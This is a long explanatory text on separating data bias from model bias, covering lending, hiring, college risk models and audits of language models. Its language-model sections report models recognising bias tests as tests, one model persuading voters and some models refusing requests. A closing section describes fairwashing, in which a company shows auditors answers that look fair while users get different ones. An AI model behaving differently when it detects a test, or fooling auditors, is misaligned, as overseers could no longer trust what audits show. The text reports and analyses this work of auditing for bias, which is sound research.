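The first term is the noise. It is the same for any two models with the same features, so subtracting one model's error from the other's removes it.

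The paper's formula implies that differences in how predictable the groups are do not cancel when two models' error rates are compared. Suppose some applicants have a 30% chance of default. Predicting that they will all repay is wrong 30% of the time, and predicting that they will all default is wrong 70% of the time, so the worse prediction adds 40 percentage points to the error rate. For applicants with a 10% chance of default, the worse prediction adds 80 points. Two models can therefore each depart from the best prediction equally often in both groups and still differ in disparity, because one group is harder to predict. An auditor who has scores as well as decisions should compare squared errors too.

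Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) draw a similar boundary in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. They estimated the highest accuracy a model could reach, with perfect knowledge of the population, if its gap between groups had to stay below some limit. They attribute this ceiling to the data, and any shortfall from it to the development of the model. On standard datasets, including COMPAS, the best existing fairness methods came close to the estimated ceiling. When one group's records had more missing values than the other's, the ceiling fell, and better algorithms couldn't raise it.

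Both approaches treat the recorded labels as correct, so a model that perfectly reproduced a double standard in those labels would have no error to break down by source. They also treat a missing feature as a property of the data, although the lender decided what to ask on its form.

### Dividing blame with Shapley values

Yona and colleagues wanted a rule for dividing credit or blame between data and algorithm even when the two interact. They adapted the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the members one at a time, records how much each contributes when added, and averages each member's contributions over every possible order. Here the members are the individual training examples and the algorithm, with a baseline algorithm used until the actual one is added.

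They proved that only one rule meets five conditions. For instance, the shares must add up to the whole, and an algorithm identical to the baseline must get nothing. Under this rule,

algorithm's share = average of (algorithm's result − baseline's result)

where the average runs over training sets of every size, from no examples to all of them, chosen at random from the real training set.

Yona and colleagues applied the rule to a logistic regression that classifies faces as male or female. It was trained on 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. On 800 test photographs it was 94% accurate overall, but 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. Using a baseline that they assumed to be perfectly fair, they attributed 22.1 points of this gap to the algorithm and the remaining 0.8 to the photographs.

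The algorithm's 22.1-point share is weak evidence that the algorithm is at fault. A perfectly fair baseline has a gap of zero at every training-set size, so the algorithm's share is just its average gap across all the sizes. That average is close to the 22.9-point gap with all 1,000 photographs, which means that the gap was about as large with fewer of these photographs. The calculation doesn't include a balanced set, so it doesn't show what would have happened with one.

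A different baseline changes the split completely. The algorithm's share is 22.1 minus the baseline's own average gap. The table assumes that each baseline has no gap before training. The middle row is invented, and the others follow from the published figures.

| Baseline | Its average gap | Assigned to the algorithm | Assigned to the photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coin toss, or a perfect classifier | 0 | 22.1 | 0.8 |
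| Another trained classifier | 15 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| The same logistic regression | 22.1 | 0 | 22.9 |

The classifier, the photographs and the test are the same in every row. The first row is a poor basis for blaming a developer, because a coin toss is useless and a perfect classifier may not exist. A trained classifier that the developer could have used instead would be a more informative reference.

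The constant classifier that Yona and colleagues suggest as an example of a perfectly fair baseline doesn't fit this task. A classifier that always predicted "male" would be right about every man and wrong about every woman. By their measure its gap would be 100 points, and the logistic regression would count as removing 77.9 of them.

Two other features of the experiment make the data's share look small. The logistic regression worked from 128 measurements of each photograph, produced by a neural network that other researchers had trained on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The calculation treats that network as fixed, so it attributes any bias from the celebrity pictures to the algorithm. The 0.8 points are also a net figure. Photographs of Black women did the most to reduce the gap, while photographs of men tended to widen it, so a different mix might have reduced it much more.

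Averaging over small training sets can also give odd results for a model that nobody would train on so little data. In predicting ovarian cancer with the full data, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) was 69.0% accurate and logistic regression 71.9%. The random forest still got a positive share relative to logistic regression, because it did better when trained on fewer patients.

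### How the data change which algorithm is fairest

Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, ran a much larger version of the two-by-two experiment. They used more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. To control the bias exactly, they assigned each applicant to an artificial group, A or B, and in some conditions added artificial features or changed labels. They created ten versions of the data for each condition and trained six types of algorithm on them, with 50 settings each. For each version, they compared the models that caught the most fraud while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants.

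When the groups differed only in size, the models were fair on average. But with 99% of applicants in one group, individual models could be quite unfair to either group by chance. When fraud was more common in group A, the models wrongly flagged a larger share of its honest applicants and missed a smaller share of its fraudsters. Hiding the group from the model, or equalising the fraud rates in the training data, was enough to balance the errors.

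In another condition, fraud was equally common in both groups but harder to detect in group A. Both error rates were higher for group A. Equalising the fraud rates could no longer help because they were already equal, and hiding group membership from the model widened the gap in false positive rates. Random forests, the fairest algorithm in the other conditions, were the least fair and least consistent in this one.

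A bank that chose random forests because of their record on one dataset could therefore have made bias worse on another. The experiment shows that an auditor can't assume the two effects add up, but because its groups were artificial, it can't show how often real data behave this way. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* keeps its model settings the same across eight evaluations, so that differences come mainly from the domain. This design can't show whether another algorithm would have reversed the comparison between domains.

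### When predictions widen the gap in the labels

A simpler test is to check whether the gap between groups is larger in the model's predictions than in the labels it was trained on. If it is, the model has amplified the bias in the data.

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, applied this test to census records of about 48,000 Americans. In the records, women were 0.36 times as likely as men to earn more than $50,000 a year, and non-white people were 0.60 times as likely as white people. Besse and colleagues trained four types of model to predict who earned more than $50,000. The ratio for women was even lower in all four models' predictions, and the ratio for non-white people was lower in all but the decision tree's. Neither training on equal numbers of men and women nor removing gender from the data made much difference.

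Amplification often comes only from the threshold that turns scores into yes-or-no predictions, so it does not prove that the model is at fault. Suppose a model gives only two scores for high income, 0.6 and 0.2, and both are perfectly calibrated. Half of group B and a quarter of group A have the higher score, so 40% of group B and 30% of group A have high incomes, a ratio of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts a high income for 50% of group B and 25% of group A, and the ratio falls to 0.5. Better features would reduce the amplification by moving the scores closer to 0 and 1, so the data are partly responsible even here.

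Besse and colleagues raised the ratio for women to about 0.8 just by lowering the women's threshold. Overall accuracy fell only moderately, but the number of women wrongly predicted to have a high income rose sharply.

A model can also pass the test and still be needlessly unfair. The original lending model refuses 50% of group A and 30% of group B, exactly the shares that would default, so there is no amplification. But its gap in false positive rates is twice the newer model's.

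### The case against the data and the case against the model

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *AIM*, argue that models inherit their bias from training data. An algorithm's only information about either group comes from the records, and a better algorithm will reproduce a fault in the labels more faithfully. The health-care study supports this view, since changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the highest scores. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) concludes that regulators should govern the mixture of training data as well as the outputs.

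People who blame the data may often put too much emphasis on groups missing from it. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), biased labels mattered more than underrepresentation. Unequal group sizes also did little harm on average in the fraud results, and balancing them did little good in the census results. The book reviews are a counterexample. More data from the smaller group does help when a shortage of examples causes the errors.

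Hooker argues in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* that choices about the model matter as well as the data. For example, accuracy for underrepresented groups can be affected by the length of training and by differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker objects to relying on "data fixes" because their preconditions are hard to meet. The developer must know in advance which attributes will lead to harm, and must have complete and reliable labels for them.

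A developer can also choose between models that fit the same data equally well. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) illustrates this with two ways of separating successful from unsuccessful job applicants, which are equally accurate on the same records but treat the two groups being compared differently. Attributing bias to the data also doesn't show how to remove it. *Position* (2026) objects that fairness researchers can measure bias after training but can't predict which changes to the data would remove it, so they rely on trial and error.

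Both sides can be right about the same model, because they make different comparisons. In the lender's case with the fourth number at 21, new records remove 9.5 points once the method is right, and a new method removes 10 points once the records are right. The evidence for blaming the data is strongest where the labels are wrong, because no algorithm that treats them as correct can be relied on to undo the error. Where an equally accurate model with a smaller gap already exists, the evidence for blaming the model is strongest.

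*getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems*, an article in Tech Policy Press, rejects attempts to locate the source of bias. It lists several places where the problem with Amazon's recruitment algorithm might have lain, including the training data, the choice of algorithm, the marginalisation of women in the technology industry, and the belief that an algorithm can be fair, and concludes that people who claim to locate such problems are really creating them. Choosing the alternatives to compare does require judgement, and a split between data and algorithm doesn't settle who is responsible, since the lender chose both. But once the alternatives are named, how much each would reduce the gap is a matter of fact.

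### What an auditor can attribute from outside

An outside auditor who sees only the lender's outputs knows two of the table's four numbers, 23 for the lender's method on old records and 11 for the auditor's own method on new records. To get the other two, the auditor would need the lender's records for one and its algorithm for the other.

Sending a model more queries won't show whether its bias came from the data or from the model itself. Suppose one lender's model learned a penalty for group A from biased records, while another lender's programmers wrote the same penalty in by hand. The two models give every applicant the same score, so no set of outputs could distinguish them. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) warns that audits that rely on queries let companies conceal the root of the problem.

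The auditor can still test some possible sources of the gap. If the auditor has scores as well as decisions, they can easily recalculate the gap at other thresholds to see how much the lender's choice of threshold matters. If they have outcomes, they can test for amplification. They can also use several algorithms to train models on the new records. If the models' gaps range from 10 to 12 points, the choice of algorithm matters little on those records, though it might have mattered more on the old ones.

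Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, propose another test: training a model on men only and testing it on women, then doing the reverse. They suggest that a large rise in error can help distinguish biased data from a biased model. But the error would rise whenever the relationship between features and outcomes differs between the two groups, whether that difference is real or comes from biased labels. The test also examines newly trained models rather than the deployed one.

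An auditor with the training records can fit the reference's method to them, which gives the third number. With the training code as well, the auditor can fit the lender's method to new records and complete the table. The auditor can also search the training records for individual cases of unequal treatment. For example, the method in *AIM* flags a rejected woman's application if similar men were accepted and those acceptances were typical for men like them. Liu and colleagues then remove a small number of the most suspect records and retrain the model.

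### Following a gap through the pipeline

An auditor with access to each stage of a system can see where a gap appears. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) audited an early warning system that Centennial College in Ontario uses to predict which new students will fail to complete their programs. They didn't have the production model, so they rebuilt it from the college's design documents and 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019. The system has separate models for domestic and international students. It then ranks students by their predicted chance of success and labels the bottom 23% High Risk, the next 27% Medium Risk and the rest Low Risk.

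A High Risk label brings extra support, so the students who lose out are those whom the system misses. The paper treats success as the positive outcome, which makes a missed student a false positive. The table shows the share of unsuccessful students whom the system identified, calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Stage | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data: domestic students who completed their programs | 73% | 59% |
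| Predictions: unsuccessful domestic students identified | 68% | 77% |
| Predictions: unsuccessful international students identified | 74% | 82% |
| Final tiers: unsuccessful students labelled High Risk | 63% | 74% |

McConvey and colleagues conclude that the tiers amplify the disparity, and that the gap comes from the decision to use fixed quotas, not from the model's predictions. Their figures support the first claim only weakly and don't support the second. The predictions already had a gap of 8 or 9 points between men and women, and the tiers raised it to about 11. For international students, they compare a ratio of 1.12 in High Risk labels with a ratio of 1.08 in the models' accuracy. Those ratios measure different things, and the accuracies they report, 91% and 82%, give a ratio of 1.11, not 1.08.

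Their more convincing criticism is that staff treat the Medium Risk tier as a sign of moderate need, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed. The tier actually covers predicted chances of success from about 40% to 80%, where the model is least certain.

Finding the stage where a gap appears is also different from finding what would remove it. McConvey and colleagues had the records and the design, so they could have tried another algorithm or definition of success, but they report results only for the college's own choices. A stage can involve both the data and the model. When they trained the replica, they balanced successful and unsuccessful students by adding synthetic records, a modelling decision that changed the data.

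The data may also contain the effects of earlier decisions, as the pneumonia records did. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), another study of early warning systems, used records from a college that had previously run such systems and support programs. The college had not recorded which students received help, so nobody can tell which students passed only because of it.

An organization's full cooperation isn't enough if it didn't keep the necessary records. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed candidates through seven stages of recruitment at Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa. The agency had no record of the keywords its analysts chose for a vacancy, why they included or excluded a candidate, or what employers did with the shortlist. Candidates over 55 were missing from the pipeline. The study identified several ways disparities could arise but could not fully separate them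 with the available data.

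## Comparing language models with their peers and their base models

Auditors often use other language models as the reference, either a panel of peers or the audited model's own base model, because slant in a model's answers is hard to check directly. An auditor can check a lender's prediction once the borrower repays or defaults, but no later event shows whether a chatbot's answer about Taiwan's political status was slanted. The auditor can check the names and dates, but an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what one side would have mentioned. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would contain.

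### Measuring distance from a panel

*Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) calls a model relatively biased on a topic if its answers differ systematically from other models' answers to the same questions. The paper treats the other models' consensus as a stand-in for the truth, without assuming that any one of them is unbiased. The method needs only the models' answers, which it scores in two ways.

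The first score uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The one they chose also takes an instruction about what to look for, such as political censorship. For each question, a model's deviation is its average distance from the answers of the other K − 1 models:

deviation of model j = 1/(K − 1) × Σ distance(answer of j, answer of k)

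The sum runs over every other model k, and the distance is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. The model's score is the average over all the questions. The score has no sign, so a model that praises a government more than its peers do can get the same score as one that criticises it more.

For the second score, a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10. On Arbabi and Kerschbaum's scale, 1 is fully neutral and factual, 5 is noticeably reserved, 8 is close to propaganda and 9 is a refusal or near-total evasion. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o as judges and kept both out of the panel because judges may favour their own answers, though GPT-4o also wrote the questions.

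Despite the method's name, this score is only partly relative, because the judge applies a fixed description of neutrality before anyone compares the models. That description is a second reference, and any slant in it affects the ratings.

The panel had eight models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large, Mistral Large, two versions of DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4. One version of DeepSeek R1 ran on DeepSeek's own website and the other on Amazon's cloud service. The two versions of Llama 4 were Meta's chatbot and the open model that anyone can download. The panel included the audited models, and the method compares each of them with the other seven. All eight answered 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, 100 on topics sensitive in the United States, and ten in each of five categories about Meta.

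| Audit | Score | Audited model | Other models | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's website, on China | Gemini's rating | 7.01 | 2.60 | 0.22 |
| | GPT-4o's rating | 7.05 | 2.19 | 0.37 |
| | Embedding | 0.056 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek's website, on the US | Gemini's rating | 2.53 | 2.45 | 0.48 |
| | GPT-4o's rating | 2.04 | 1.83 | 0.42 |
| | Embedding | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
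| Meta's chatbot, on Meta | Gemini's rating | 5.22 | 3.11 | 0.97 |
| | Embedding | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

(The margin is the largest difference that Arbabi and Kerschbaum treat as unimportant.)

DeepSeek R1 stood out on questions about China on DeepSeek's own website but not on Amazon's service. Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, but the open Llama 4 did not. The version of R1 on DeepSeek's website also scored high on questions about censorship by Meta, a topic unrelated to China.

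### An equivalence test written backwards

Arbabi and Kerschbaum use an equivalence test to decide which differences matter. An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that two averages are equal. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that they differ by at least some margin m:

standard null hypothesis: |audited model's average − panel's average| ≥ m

Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the model is close enough to its peers. The paper's formula has "<" where the standard form has "≥", so its null hypothesis is inverted. Under that formula, small p-values would be evidence of bias, but in this test they are evidence of similarity.

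The mistake seems confined to the formula, because the published calculations follow the standard test. For the American questions, both of the test's p-values are small, and the paper correctly concludes that DeepSeek R1 is equivalent to its peers.

Another problem is that the paper labels a model "potentially relatively biased" whenever the test fails to show equivalence, even though the test can fail simply because there are too few questions. GPT-4o rated DeepSeek R1 0.21 points above its peers on American topics, well within the margin of 0.42, and the larger p-value was 0.037. With 50 questions instead of 100, and the same averages and margin, that p-value would have been about 0.11, and the method would have labelled the model potentially biased only because there was less data.

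This objection does not undermine the findings about China and Meta. Gemini's ratings put Meta's chatbot 3.4 standard errors above the margin, and the China results are even further above it, so the data support a real difference and not just a failure to show similarity.

The margin is 2.81 times the standard deviation of the panel members' average scores, so a smaller deviation counts as bias when the peers' scores are closer together. By Gemini's ratings, the margin was more than four times as wide for the Meta questions as for the China questions.

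### The same weights on two websites

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If DeepSeek and Amazon ran R1 with the same weights, training can't explain why the answers differed. The cause must be something other than the weights, such as hidden instructions added to each question, a filter that blocks certain questions or answers, or different numerical settings.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute the difference to "alignment", which usually includes further training. Further training changes the weights, so it could explain the difference only if the two sites ran different versions of the model. An outsider can't rule that out from the answers alone. The assumption of identical weights is less safe for Meta's chatbot, since Meta could have trained it further after releasing the open model.

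Comparing two hosts that run identical weights reveals only what one of them adds, because any censorship in the weights affects both. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1 also censors its answers when people run it on their own computers. They collected about 10,030 questions that triggered this behaviour. In 97% of cases, R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused.

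They also used other models as a reference to separate political censorship from ordinary caution, discarding any question that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or a small Llama model flagged as unsafe. This mattered because o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the questions in an existing collection on sensitive Chinese topics, many of which asked for something harmful.

Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 censored, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors questions. But the two studies are compatible if R1's weights contain some censorship and DeepSeek's website adds more.

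Occasionally a model's responses show signs of an outside filter. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen3 Max returned a technical error in response to sensitive questions, which suggests that the server blocked the questions before they reached the model. Usually an auditor needs the weights to distinguish a filter's effects from the model's own behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between them in closed models "empirically opaque".

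### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

An auditor who has the weights of both a fine-tuned model and its base can also compare what happens inside them. As a language model processes a sentence, it computes vectors called hidden states. Jeliński and colleagues use them to test whether fine-tuning has moved a social group closer to unpleasant ideas:

1. Fine-tuning rearranges the whole space of hidden states, so the vectors from two models are not directly comparable. The method therefore describes each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 neutral anchor sentences, such as "Women use technology in their daily routines." Both models use the same anchors, so the first number in each description always means similarity to the first anchor.
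2. The auditor takes 50 neutral sentences about a group (for instance, that its members go to the park), 100 positive sentences and 100 negative ones. In each model, the group's score B is its average distance from the negative sentences minus its average distance from the positive ones.
3. The bias shift is ΔB = B in the fine-tuned model − B in the base model. A negative shift means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

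To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on harmless data and on harmful data, then blended the resulting weights in several proportions to get models in between. They did this with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. They used three benchmarks to measure how much bias had changed in the models' actual output.

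ΔB correlated significantly with the change in output in 15 of the 18 settings. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.84. The AUC for detecting increased bias ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, where 0.5 would be guessing. Each model contributed several data points, and when the researchers accounted for this, the correlation was distinguishable from zero in 14 settings.

The results for Gemma, the smallest of the three models, were weak. Its correlations were 0.31 to 0.37 in absolute value with full fine-tuning and fell to 0.04 in one LoRA setting. It also failed a basic check, because two Gemma models fine-tuned on the same data differed more in ΔB than two fine-tuned on different data. For Llama, pairs trained on the same data differed about one-eighth as much as pairs trained on different data.

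Even for Llama, ΔB is better at detecting harmful training data than at measuring how much of it there is. The researchers trained 21 more Llama models on mixtures with different shares of harmful data. The average ΔB fell from 0.27 with no harmful data to −0.02 with 10%, but only to −0.11 with 100%. ΔB also can't identify which groups the fine-tuning affected.

A shift in representation is not itself an unfair outcome, such as a lost job or an insulting answer, and ΔB could fall for innocent reasons. One of the negative sentences is "They lived under oppression for decades," so a model that learned more about a group's persecution might move the group closer to that sentence without becoming prejudiced against the group. Some of the shift may also come from a change in how often the model refuses requests, an effect the researchers did not separate out.

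The measure is still useful for deciding which models to test properly. It took about three minutes per model, while the benchmarks took between nine minutes and more than two and a half hours. But because the measure subtracts the base model's associations, it can't detect a prejudice that fine-tuning left unchanged.

### When the panel is wrong

A peer comparison can't detect a bias that the whole panel of models shares. This is hard to demonstrate with political questions, because people disagree about the right answers. Hiring provides a clearer test, because a fair model should treat two applications alike if they differ only in the applicant's name.

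Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 such pairs, with one typically Black name and one typically White name per pair. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. All nine gaps were statistically significant, but two were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The other four models had no significant gap.

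Suppose an auditor had judged two of the later models against the average of the other 12. A positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Actual gap | Average gap of the other 12 | Apparent gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | −0.84 | +0.70 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 significantly favoured Black names but would look almost neutral. GPT-5.4-mini, whose gap was indistinguishable from zero, would appear to favour White names.

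Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with each model acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Comparing the five models with one another would show which had the largest gap, but not that all of them put women at a disadvantage. Some of the gap came from wording, because the female versions used phrases like "people manager" where the male ones used "technical lead". Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap.

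Measuring bias against a consensus can also penalise correct answers. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a question on which most models confidently repeated a myth in similar words, while two gave cautious answers based on evidence. Suppose that six of eight models repeat a myth word for word, the other two give the same correct answer, and the distance between the two answers is 0.7. The embedding formula gives each correct model a deviation of 6/7 × 0.7, or 0.6, and each mistaken model a deviation of 2/7 × 0.7, or 0.2, so the correct models would look three times as biased as the mistaken ones.

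Someone therefore has to read the unusual answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) did this for answers that disagreed with those of at least 9 of 11 other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. In one case, Grok 4 tried to persuade voters to support Kamala Harris, which was clearly a fault. In other cases, Claude models applied stricter moral standards than the rest and refused the request. Whether such a refusal is a fault depends on the request.

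Adding more models to the panel would not remove the errors that models from different companies share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture as possible causes. The result also depends on which models are on the panel. If all of them avoided the subject of Tiananmen Square, for example, a candid answer would be the outlier. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their models were Western and that Eastern ones might have given a different result.

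Comparing judge models with one another has the same weakness. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) measures each judge's bias by how far its scores differ from the consensus of the other judges, so this measure would not detect a bias that all the judges shared.

### Decisions about people

Scores for slanted content can't replace the fairness metrics used for lenders and courts, because a model can write neutrally about race and still reject Black applicants more often. Slanted content also doesn't always disadvantage a particular group, since an evasive answer about Tiananmen Square misinforms everyone who asks.

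In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used base models as the reference for hiring decisions. They had ten models and their base versions choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest different races, genders and ages. They then estimated the difference in disparity, Δ, which is how much each gap in callbacks changed with post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

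Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. The developer of one model, Olmo, had also released versions from intermediate stages of training. Across these versions, the age bias grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants by skills and experience.

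The base models are a questionable standard because their choices depended less on qualifications, and a model that chose at random would have no age gap. The comparison is good evidence that post-training added a preference for younger applicants, but it doesn't show that an employer would do better with a base model.

Post-trained models also agreed with one another more. The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% with base models to 17.3% with post-trained ones, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Bone and colleagues think that qualifications explain most of the agreement. But if every employer's model makes the same choice, an applicant rejected because of bias can't get around it by applying elsewhere. Someone comparing a model with its peers would take that agreement as a good sign.

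In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a model together with the one it came from. They gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The second version kept the same applicant and loan but replaced the neighbourhood's statistics with those of a mostly White area of similar income in the same metropolitan area.

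Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-area version 12.0 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 8.8 points for Llama-Open-Finance-8B, which was fine-tuned from that model for financial work. With the original Llama as the reference, Δ is −3.2 points, so the financial model looks fairer.

The reasons for denial complicate that result. Agarwal and colleagues looked at applicants whom a model denied in both versions of the application, in 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. In eight of these, the financial version of Llama cited insufficient cash significantly more often for the minority area. In seven, it cited credit history more often, although the applications contained no credit information. The original Llama had neither disparity under the same prompt. Another model, Mistral 7B, denied both versions of the application at nearly the same rate, so an audit of decisions alone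 would have missed that it listed more reasons for minority areas, such as 3.47 against 2.56 for Hispanic areas in New York.

The missing credit scores may have exaggerated the gaps, because the models had little information besides the neighbourhood. All four models were also much smaller than the ones a lender would probably use.

The hiring and mortgage studies found opposite biases in the same model. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names more than any other model in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, yet it had the largest average gap against minority areas in the mortgage audit. The studies differed in how they signalled race as well as in task, since one varied names and the other varied neighbourhood statistics. Whichever difference explains the reversal, an auditor can't assume that a result for one use of a model holds for another.

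Newer and larger models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). The study tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran an equivalence test in the standard direction, with a margin of 0.067 places in a ranking, chosen in advance from an effect in an earlier study. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places. For lending and triage, the data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the margin. Listing an application first had a clearer effect, raising its rank by 0.11 places.

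They also found a weakness in tests that use nearly identical applications. When the candidates in a ranking differed only in their names, the models always ranked them equal. But the models did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When the researchers later asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality.

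## When the audited company controls the answers

The applications in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit were nearly identical, which usually revealed that they were a test of bias. A company often doesn't need such a clue, because regulators currently have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out. The company then supplies the answers itself, and the auditor can't tell from those answers alone whether users get the same ones.

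A company can defeat any comparison with a reference model by fairwashing, which means giving the auditor answers that look fair while users receive different ones. The original lender's real gap in false positive rates is 23 points, and the newer model's is 11. If the lender sent the auditor answers with an 11-point gap, the difference in disparity would be zero, while applicants still faced the 23-point gap. Distill-and-Compare is less exposed when it uses scores people have already received, taken from public records, as the COMPAS scores were.

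Auditors and users have seen different things in practice, though not always intentionally. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) mentions discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Another example, unrelated to bias, is Meta's public library of advertisements, which regulators search for scams. Carrier Management (2025) reported on internal documents about Meta's efforts to remove scam advertisements, which also made the results that Meta believed regulators were viewing look cleaner. Meta's spokesman denied any intention to mislead and said that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform, according to Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters*.

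An auditor who uses a reseller may be testing the wrong model, so the developer is sometimes not responsible for a difference from the reference model. *KBF* (2026) checked 42 language model services on eleven platforms that resell access to other companies' models, and 12 of the services were inconsistent with the model named.

### Why the auditor's expectations must stay private

An auditor who has only the company's answers has to decide whether they are fair and whether they are honest. The auditor can calculate fairness from the answers themselves, but judging honesty also requires some expectation of what honest answers would look like, perhaps from a public dataset or a reference model.

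Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor's expectations give no protection if the company knows them. The expectations must include at least one fair set of answers, because otherwise the auditor could declare the company unfair without asking it anything. A company that knows the expectations can find such a set and send it. The proof doesn't depend on how the auditor formed the expectations or how many questions the auditor asks, so a better reference model doesn't help if the company has a copy.

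The auditor's own labelled dataset is more useful, provided the labels stay secret. The auditor treats the company's answers as dishonest if more than a set share of them contradict the labels.

Of the lender's 2,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 300 in group B would default. Any set of answers with the same number of refusals in both groups must be wrong about at least 200 applicants, or 10%. With an error limit of 9%, the auditor would catch every such set. But the lender's honest answers are wrong about 32% of applicants, so the auditor would also fail an honest lender. With a limit above 32%, the auditor could easily miss answers altered to look fair.

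Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derived the auditor's chance of detecting answers altered to remove the gap between groups, assuming that every model within the limit is equally likely. The chance depends on how far the auditor's labels are from fair, compared with how much error the limit allows. It is 100% when the two are equal and zero when the labels have no gap, because the company can then make its answers fair without moving them further from the labels.

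### Experiments on employment and faces

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how large a gap in demographic parity could stay hidden. They trained models on 2018 census data from Minnesota to predict whether people aged 16 to 90 had a job, and compared people recorded only as white with everyone else. They also trained models on photographs of celebrities to predict features such as whether the person was smiling, and compared men with women.

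By altering its answers, the company could hide between 10 and 20 percentage points of unfairness, in most cases almost all of the original gap. The researchers then set the limit on errors at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task, and increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. The gap that could stay hidden fell to zero only for smiling, the easiest task. For the other tasks, some unfairness could stay hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

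An easy task allows a stricter check because honest models all reach about the same high accuracy, so the auditor can set the limit just above their error rate. Employment is harder to predict from census data, so even the best model makes many errors, and altered answers are hard to distinguish from those errors.

An altered answer is also easier to detect on an easy task, because it is more likely to be wrong. To pass the four-fifths rule, the lender would have to show the auditor an acceptance rate of 56% for group A instead of 50%, which means changing 60 refusals to acceptances. If those 60 applicants were typical of the people refused in group A, 36 would default and 24 would repay. The changes would therefore add 36 errors and remove 24, raising the overall error rate from 32% to 32.6%. If the lender's model were right about 98% of applicants, 60 changed answers would add about 58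 errors overall and raise the error rate from 2% to 4.9%.

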